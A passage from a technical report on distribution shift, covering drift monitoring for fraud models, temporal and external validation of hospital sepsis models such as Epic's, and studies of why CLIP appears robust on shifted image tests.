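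Another model in the study, an isolation forest, did much worse. It uses no fraud labels, but splits the data at random and flags payments that only a few splits separate from the rest. From the first window to the last, its F1 score (which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right) fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Ozechi attributes the decline to the shifted inputs. But the isolation forests that Ozechi trained on later windows declined by similar amounts, including the one trained on the last window, which can hardly have been out of date for its own training data. More likely, the later frauds were less unusual and so harder for any detector of unusual payments to catch. The lower fraud rate also depresses both measures.

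The random forest belongs in the row of the earlier table where conditions changed and the score held. Its flat score is some evidence of robustness, since another kind of model's score fell steeply under the same change. The evidence covers the ranking of payments under a shift in which most inputs moved slightly, and it doesn't extend to a new method of fraud.

### Shift detectors and what they measure

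Shift detectors need no labels. A two-sample test such as KS compares old and new data one input at a time, so it can miss changes in how inputs combine. If large payments used to come from old accounts and now come from new ones, the amounts and the account ages may each have the same distribution as before. A classifier trained to tell old data from new can detect this change because it uses all inputs together. With equal numbers of old and new cases, its accuracy should be near 50% if nothing has changed.

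Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. It divides the cases into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If two groups' shares of payments move from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the first group adds −0.2 × ln(0.75) = 0.058 to the PSI and the second adds 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.139, for a total of about 0.196.

The PSI measures the composition mismatch in the mixture identity but not regime sensitivity, which here is the difference in the model's error rate between the two groups. The PSI is therefore 0.196 in all three of these cases, although the error changes differently in each. If the model misclassifies 3% of payments in both groups, its error stays at 3%. If it misclassifies 3% in the first group and 15% in the second, its error rises from 5.4% to 7.8%. This rise of 2.4 points is the 12-point difference between the groups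 multiplied by the 20-point change in the mix. If the two rates are swapped, the error falls from 12.6% to 10.2%.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means significant change that calls for action. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes a version of these bands to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, and reports criticism that the bands ignore sample size and the number of groups. Another common rule sets the alarm threshold at 0.2, and the PSI in the example is just below it.

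Ba replaces the fixed bands with a chi-squared test. With n old cases, m new ones and r groups, nm/(n + m) × PSI follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed and the samples are large enough. For two groups, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 30 old and 30 new payments, the example gives 15 × 0.196 = 2.9, which is below that threshold and could be chance. With 1,000 of each, it gives 98, well above the threshold.

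The same formula explains why large systems produce so many alarms. With Ozechi's sample sizes, nm/(n + m) is about 50,600, and a move from 80/20 to 79.6/20.4 is statistically significant. Even if the two groups had error rates of 3% and 15%, that move would raise the overall error by only 0.05 points. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites Eck and colleagues' study of deployed supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

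Some analysts multiply the PSI by m alone, which is correct only if the reference distribution is known exactly. In Ba's simulations with five groups and equal samples, this mistake raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. The PSI is also undefined when a group is empty in one of the samples, as happens when a wholly new kind of payment appears, because the logarithm then has no finite value. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some groups are small, because it stays finite.

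Refining these monitors, or adding more of the same type, doesn't help detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million Lending Club consumer loans issued over 11 years, monitoring the model's scores, inputs, prediction entropy and confidence. Disturbing the inputs raised their PSI by up to 1.84, but altering only the outcomes changed none of the readings in any window. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports the same pattern on the IEEE-CIS data, where combined monitoring detected all the injected covariate shifts but none of the pure concept drift. Fraudsters have good reason to cause this kind of drift by making their payments look genuine.

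### Late and missing labels

Much research on concept drift assumes that labels arrive immediately, as Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). Fraud labels can take 30 to 180 days to arrive, and loan labels one to three years.

If the delay in labels is unrelated to the model and to the label itself, the score on confirmed cases is out of date but not biased, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). The score becomes biased when the model's decision or the label affects which labels arrive. Both happen in fraud detection. A blocked payment never goes through, so no customer can dispute it. The bank may therefore never learn that the payment was genuine, and the false alarm is then missing from the model's production record. Fraud usually comes to light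 through a complaint, and the payment looks genuine until then, so a model that missed many frauds last month will seem better today than it will in six months.

Some methods estimate the current error from the inputs and the model's own output. One of them, confidence-based performance estimation, assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If the model blocks 100 payments and gives each a 90% probability of fraud, the estimate is ten mistakes. This works as long as the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of such payments are fraudulent. If customers start making genuine payments of the same kind and the fraudulent share drops to 60%, the model makes 40 mistakes but the estimate is still ten. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that under concept drift such estimates usually overstate the model's performance.

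Importance weighting uses old cases with known labels and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the PSI example, old payments from the first group get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and those from the second get 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted error of the old cases is then 7.8%, which is the correct error rate for the new mix of payments, and no new labels are needed. This method assumes that the error within each group has stayed the same, as it does under covariate shift when the groups capture everything relevant.

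No analysis of the inputs can confirm that assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same old data and the same new inputs can fit one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift. For example, suppose that 2% of payments in the first group and 20% in the second used to be fraudulent. If the fraud rate within each group is unchanged, the move to 60/40 raises the overall fraud rate from 5.6% to 9.2%. If frauds and genuine payments instead each keep their old split between the groups, only a rise in fraud to 42% of all payments can explain the new mix. Both figures fit the observed inputs perfectly, and any bank would dismiss the second only because of its general knowledge of fraud.

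### Testing candidate causes

A shift in the inputs may come from a data error rather than a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the recorded listening activity drops. People may be listening less, which would mean more of them are about to leave. Or a faulty database join may have failed to match users with their activity and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

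The researchers simulated both causes and measured the error of three estimates of the model's F1 score. One assumed no change. Another used importance weighting, which treats the shift as a change in the population. The third used optimal transport, which pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old labels, as if only the recorded values had changed.

| Actual cause | Error if no change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
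|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when its assumption about the cause is right, but less accurate than assuming no change when that assumption is wrong. When both causes are present, neither method does better than assuming no change.

The proposed remedy is to reproduce the observed changes in old data with known labels. Engineers first log what the data pipeline does, for example how often a join fails or how old a stored table is. If a user's age is now missing in 60% of cases, they delete it from old cases at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault has not affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the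 known labels. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they repeat the test without that fault.

On 12 benchmark datasets with missing-data faults, the method's F1 estimates were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with the same kind of fault, however, assuming no change gave a better F1 estimate, off by 2.9 points compared with the method's 3.4.

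These tests assumed that the engineers had logged every fault, and the estimates got worse when they missed some. The reweighting also assumes that people who are alike on the untouched variables still behave as they used to, which excludes much of concept drift. As a result, in a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, with labels arriving after 37 days, the method missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8, when the observed share of leavers nearly doubled from the week before. None of the injected faults had caused the drop. The method was more useful for choosing repairs. In week 6, fixing a failed join would have gained little, even though the failure affected a substantial share of users, and fixing a changed table of payment types would have gained more.

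### Disagreement between models

Operators can also train several models for the same task and see where they differ, since models with similar scores can still give different outputs. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors, then tested them on a later period, after a gap. The models had similar errors in both periods, were about equally well calibrated, and lost accuracy at a similar rate as noise increased. Yet the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. Two fraud models with equally flat scores could differ in the same way, so that a change of regime would hurt one more than the other.

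When two fraud models make yes-or-no decisions, the rate at which they disagree gives a minimum for their combined error rate, without any labels. If they disagree on 10% of payments, one of them must be wrong on each of those payments, so their error rates add up to at least 10% and the worse model errs on at least 5%. This is true under every kind of shift, including concept drift. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because both models may be making the same mistakes.

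Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe D3M, an alarm based on disagreement between predictions. They train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over outputs, and draw many slightly different sets of predictions from it. To measure how much disagreement is normal, they repeatedly sample held-out old data and record, for each sample, the largest share of cases on which any set of predictions differs from the main model's. In use, D3M computes the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raises the alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the old values. The idea is that the predictions differ more on inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer.

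The tests of D3M used medical data and photographs, not fraud data. With batches of 50 cases and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of tissue from different hospitals, 74% in a set of photographs and 69% in heart-disease data. The heart-disease result varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better on the photographs (83%) and the heart-disease data (82%), but it needs the training data and further training while in use. D3M also raised few false alarms on hospital records that drifted harmlessly over time.

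D3M's mathematical guarantee assumes that the shift does not change the correct label for a given input. If fraudsters copy an existing kind of genuine payment, the inputs look familiar, the models' predictions agree as usual, and D3M raises no alarm. D3M can also fail without concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the models can disagree no more on new inputs than on old ones, the detection rate is only of the order of the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. This is more likely when the main model is poorly trained, because the alternative models then already differ from it a good deal on familiar data.

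To detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, the operator needs labels, though not very many. A bank can have investigators check a random sample of recent payments, including some that the model flagged for blocking. It needs roughly 800 payments to distinguish an error rate of 7.8% from the usual 5.4% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. This method can detect a rise in errors whatever the cause, if the investigators can settle each case without waiting for the customer to complain.

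## Hospital risk models in later years and other hospitals

A hospital risk model uses a patient's electronic health record to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death or a serious infection. Many of these models predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, because early treatment saves lives. Hospitals usually know within days whether a patient fell ill, while a bank may wait months to learn about a fraud, so researchers have been able to test many hospital models on patients from later years and from other hospitals.

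Most of them report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the ROC-AUC in the fraud study. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it stays the same if every risk estimate doubles, even though the number of alarms at a fixed threshold would rise.

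### What a random split leaves out

Developers often test a model by setting aside a random share of their records. If the records run from 2015 to 2020, each test patient was treated in the same month as some of the training patients, by the same staff, under the same protocols and while the same viruses were circulating. The test therefore shows whether the model works for new patients in familiar regimes, but not how it will do in 2021, because neither the training data nor the test data includes that year.

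In temporal validation, researchers train the model on earlier patients and test it on later ones from the same hospital, which covers changes over time, such as new treatments. External validation uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, so it covers differences between hospitals, such as the patients they treat and the blood tests their doctors order. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

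In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognise COVID-19 from routine blood tests at a hospital in Linz, Austria. They computed the AUROC in three ways to measure how much the choice of evaluation method matters.

| Test patients | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all patients from 2019 and 2020 | 0.965 | 0.963 |
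| Random fifth of the patients from 2020 | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| All patients from November and December 2020 | 0.796 | 0.814 |

In the first test, most of the patients without COVID-19 came from 2019, before the virus reached Austria, and were easy to tell apart from those with it. The second test included only people the hospital had tested for the virus, often because they had symptoms. Only the third test is a temporal validation. Its lower score may be partly due to a shortage of training cases, since the hospital had 291 positive cases before November and 785 in the last two months, while the random split of the 2020 patients gave the models about 620 to learn from. But a hospital that deployed the model at the end of October would have had the same shortage, so an AUROC of about 0.80 is the realistic figure.

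Performance fell much less for the same hospital's models for predicting death among COVID-19 patients. The random forest's AUROC fell from 0.881 with random splits to 0.857 when tested on the last two months.

### A decade at one Boston hospital

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied a longer period in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Four hours after a patient's admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a remaining stay of more than three days, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week. They then applied these networks, without updating them, to later patients. As a baseline, they trained new networks on each later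 period to check whether the later patients were simply harder to predict.

Sepsis prediction worsened most, with AUROC falling by up to 0.090. Guo and colleagues illustrated the result with an example of 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm that goes off whenever the estimated risk exceeds 10%.

| Training data | Test patients | Missed cases among 11 with sepsis | False alarms among 89 without |
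|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with a robustness method | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

On the later patients, the old model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its original test. The network trained on 2017–2019 data did about as well on those patients as the old model had done on patients from its own period, so the old model did worse because it was out of date, not because the later patients were harder to predict.

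The study also tested several methods meant to make models robust. Most treat each three-year period as a separate environment and look for patterns that hold in every period. Another gives extra weight to the period with the largest errors. The method in the table, domain adversarial learning, trains the model so that a second network cannot predict a patient's period from the model's internal representation. This method also used 1,500 records from 2017–2019 without their outcomes. None of the methods did much better than ordinary training on the same 2008–2016 records. The improvement over the old model came from the added patients, but they both introduced newer conditions and more than tripled the amount of data, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

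A hospital would like to detect such a decline before it has scored the outcomes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined whether changes in the data were linked to changes in performance, using 239,246 admissions from the same database. They trained a separate model to predict death in hospital for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on all twelve years. They also measured, without using the models, how much the distribution of the data differed between years. Both analyses split the years into an early and a late group at about 2014, and models did best on years from their own group. For nearly all the performance measures, the two groupings agreed more than expected by chance (p-values of 0.02 to 0.03).

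The probable cause is the hospital's switch in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the code system for diagnoses (the database blurs dates by up to a year). The patients' illnesses may not have changed. The evidence for an early warning is weak because it rests on a single event. The twelve years are consecutive, so they aren't independent cases, and any two measures that each changed once near the middle of the period would agree. The method also doesn't forecast how much accuracy a model will lose.

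AUROC fell much further at a Romanian hospital. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025) predicted which infections with *Acinetobacter* bacteria would resist every antibiotic tested. The AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation (repeated random splits) on data from 2020 to 2023, and 0.586 on infections from 2024. This result deserves little weight. Luchian and colleagues give the size of the 2024 test set as 60 infections in some places and 93 in others, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.468 to 0.695, includes 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. The training data had only 134 resistant infections for 65 input variables. Worse, the inputs include the laboratory results for 25 antibiotics, which also determine the label. A model that had learned this definition would have kept its score in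 any year, and a doctor who already has the results doesn't need a prediction.

### From Boston to Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, is an external validation across countries. Its main model is a neural network that uses hourly measurements to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next six hours. The researchers trained it on the Boston data and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The model's AUROC was 0.84 on Boston test patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

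The size of this drop depends on how one scores the patients who never had sepsis. A sepsis patient's scored record ends when the sepsis begins. If the other patients' records run until discharge, they include the last, healthy hours of the stay, which are easy to classify. Onset matching instead pairs each patient without sepsis at random with a sepsis patient and cuts the record off at the hour when the sepsis patient fell ill. This lowered the Boston score by 0.06 and hardly changed the Berlin score, so the drop shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. For predictions one hour ahead, the drop was 0.08. Do and colleagues prefer scoring without matching because real monitoring continues until discharge.

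The Berlin patients would also have triggered more false alarms. With a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis onsets, patients without sepsis would have set off an alarm about every four hours in Boston and about every two hours in Berlin.

Some of the drop may come from a difference in how infection was labeled rather than from a less accurate model. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred an infection from at least three days of antibiotic treatment. The model also received indicators of which measurements were missing, which partly reflect how a hospital usually orders tests. Distance between hospitals alone explains little, because in the group's earlier work the performance of models trained on the Boston data fell by 0.07 and 0.09 on two other European datasets, but by 0.10 on a dataset from other American hospitals.

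### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation tested a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

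Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below its developer's own figures. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that in that study the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alarms were correct.

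Failure to transfer to a new hospital explains only part of the gap between the two sets of figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers explained that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm after that point adds little. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external studies with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83.

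Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of boosted decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. The model uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the model through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on.

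| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 20% |

The last column is for thresholds that catch 60% of the cases. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The improvement therefore doesn't come from easier patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

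Composition mismatch may explain the differences between the sites. Sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay, and the two sites with the lowest AUROCs had the smallest share of early cases. Even if the model did equally well on each type of case at every site, its overall AUROC would vary with the mix of cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues favour this explanation but didn't evaluate the model on the two types separately, so it remains unconfirmed. Thresholds did not transfer between sites either. The risk score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

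### Models that kept their scores

Some models have maintained their performance for years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre in Germany. The patients came from the years after the training data ended, up to 2021. The researchers found no significant change in any AUROC, even during the pandemic. They note that at another hospital, the pandemic more than doubled a sepsis model's alert rate, and the hospital switched the model off.

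A model's alert workload can grow even when its AUROC is stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the AUROC moved only from 0.963 to 0.956. Sepsis affected 1.7% of patients in both years and the model missed about the same share of cases throughout, so the share of alerts that were correct must have fallen by about a third. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that patient records had grown longer, which gave the model more findings that could raise its risk estimate. At the heart centre, the sepsis alert rate stayed at about 13%.

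More varied training data might explain why the rankings held, but this study can't establish that, because the researchers trained and tested each model at a single hospital. The AUROC was stable at both hospitals, although the community hospital's training data covered nine years of general patients and the specialised heart centre's covered two years, which is slight evidence against this explanation. The Boston study also casts doubt on it. Its models for death and ventilation held up better over time than those for sepsis, although all of them were trained on the same hospital's patients from the same years, so how well a model lasts depends partly on what it predicts.

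There are also reasons to treat the German result with caution. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, the company that developed the models. The researchers also scored the predictions at the end of each stay, because the diagnosis codes for sepsis and delirium don't record when the condition began. By then the record may contain signs of an illness that doctors have already found, so the task is easier than giving an early warning.

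### When doctors act on the alarm

Unlike a weather forecast, a sepsis alarm is supposed to change the outcome it predicts, which makes a hospital model's production record hard to interpret.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody saw the model's output. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so it catches 60% of the cases and 30% of its alarms are right. Now suppose that doctors see the alarms and prevent sepsis in 20 of the 60 by treating them early. The record then contains 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Because the alarms helped prevent the other 20, the model appears to have caught only 50% of cases, and only 20% of its alarms appear to have been right. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would assign too low a risk to patients like those 20.

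Alarms can also make a model look better. Under Sepsis-3, a suspected infection means that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If alarms prompt doctors to do this for 10 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, those patients count as sepsis cases. If no cases are prevented, the record then contains 110 cases. The model flagged 70 of them (64%), and 35% of its alarms appear to be right. Patients whose sepsis goes untreated are never recorded as missed cases.

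Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results. They give two reasons to think it was small: the frequency of sepsis did not change after the new version went live, and all four systems had already been using alarms from the old version. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the number of recorded cases can stay the same while the mix of cases changes. If doctors who trust the model order fewer cultures for patients without an alarm, 10 missed cases could drop out of a record of 100 while 10 flagged patients enter it. The model would then appear to have caught 70% of cases instead of 60%.

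The researchers also scored the model using only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUROCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This check gives no credit for predicting what clinicians already suspected, but it still includes labels that exist only because an alarm prompted an order. Running both versions without showing staff the alarms would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A hospital that has never used such a model can run it silently before switching the alarms on.

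### What regulators ask for after release

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect manufacturers to monitor medical AI after its release, but leave most of the method up to them. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) summarize the rules in *AEGIS*. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor devices on the market, and the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. Both are binding law. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding guidance in August 2025 that lets a manufacturer submit a plan listing future changes to a model and the criteria for making them. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes within its limits need no new submission. Neither the EU laws nor the US guidance specifies which metric should trigger an update, or at what value.

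The FDA's incident reports can also miss a slow decline, because the agency's database collects adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether the devices are safe and effective.

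AEGIS proposes the missing procedure. It compares every retrained model with the original version, because a series of small declines could pass unnoticed if each version were compared only with its predecessor. In a demonstration on public sepsis data, one retrained model caught 70.2% of cases. AEGIS would have rejected a model that caught less than 65% and referred one that caught less than 66% for clinical review. The retrained model cleared both limits, but AEGIS still referred it for clinical review because it fell short of the original's 72.3% by more than the permitted margin. AEGIS also has a separate alarm for the model already in use, since that model may be failing when no acceptable replacement exists.

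The proposal also includes a detector for shifts in the inputs. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from a second hospital and none from the first. But it would miss a change in how doctors respond to the model's alarms if the patients' measurements stayed the same.

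## Image classifiers and tests that the training data already covered

A Berlin hospital was certainly new to a sepsis model trained in Boston. We can be less sure that a test is new to an image classifier trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because those images may already include the conditions the test was meant to introduce. If they do, a high score reflects regime coverage, although it looks like robustness.

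Until about 2020, researchers mostly trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures, nearly all photographs, in 1,000 classes such as "candle" and "payphone". To test these classifiers on unfamiliar pictures, researchers built further test sets with the same classes. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles against random backgrounds, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to make models robust didn't help with natural shifts like these. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that left most of the drop in accuracy from the original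 test set.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images with their captions. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to match each image with its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the best match from a set of short texts such as "a photo of a candle", so it needs no ImageNet training. Ordinary classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy between the standard ImageNet test and ImageNet-V2, but CLIP lost only about 6, and its advantage on sketches was much larger. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes CLIP as the first model of its kind with robustness comparable to that of humans across many ImageNet shifts.

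### Effective robustness

Comparing scores on a shifted test directly would be misleading, because models that do better on the standard test usually do better on the shifted one too. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called effective robustness. One plots the two accuracies of many ordinary models against each other, fits a line, and then computes for a new model

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line predicts from the standard test

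Suppose a model gets 80% on the standard test and 70% on sketches, and the line predicts 55% on sketches at that standard accuracy. The model's effective robustness is 15 points. In terms of regime sensitivity, an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy loses 25 points on sketches and this one loses 10, and effective robustness is the difference between the two losses.

This works only if ordinary models lie close to a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that they often do. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them under several kinds of shift. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Training longer or on more data of the same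 kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

The fits are this good only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy by the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centers in a random direction. For a linear classifier, they prove that with high probability

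probit(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy before)

If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 84% falls to 76% and one of 98% falls to 92%. The random movement hardly affects accuracy, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that extra training data from other sources may contain information about the shift, and that a model trained on it can end up above the line. A model with high effective robustness may therefore have learned in a better way or been trained on the shifted conditions.

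Sometimes models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data do not fall along a line. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When random noise was added to small images, a line explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as the theory predicts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can even reverse the relation, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data. In such cases effective robustness has no clear meaning, so a tester should plot the ordinary models' accuracies on both kinds of data before using it.

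### Captions or images?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the texts used for classification, and the training objective.

To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained CLIP models on these images with the recovered text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

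They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without text, then searched the captions for class names to label 1.7 million of the images and trained the network further on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so nearly all of the gain remained without a language model. The classification texts and the training objective made little difference, and earlier studies had already ruled out the number of images as the cause.

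The experiment with ImageNet captions is the weaker of the two, because a CLIP model trained on so few images reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might matter more at a larger scale. But the Flickr experiment is strong evidence that the images are enough without the captions. How robust a model appears also depends on the reference data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites an analysis that measured robustness relative to accuracy on both ImageNet and these Flickr images. By that measure, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

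Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training images, but diversity could help in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a network to recognize shapes in any style, including styles it has never seen. Or the web images might include many sketches and paintings.

### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the coverage explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that others had used to train an open version of CLIP. They measured how similar two images are by comparing the images' representations inside a CLIP model, on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

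About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches, correctly classifying up to 69% of those with near duplicates but only 35% of those whose closest match was least similar.

The researchers then pruned the web data so that it was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They combined ImageNet with a deduplicated version of LAION, for a total of about 201 million images. For each test sketch, they found the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was closer to the sketch, removing 8.3 million images in all. They trained one CLIP model on the full set and another on the pruned set.

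Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would get about 14%, so the gain over such a model, called effective robustness, fell from roughly 36 points to 31, or about 85% of its original size. In the same experiment on renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that close resemblance to the test images accounts for only a small part of CLIP's performance.

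### Removing a whole style

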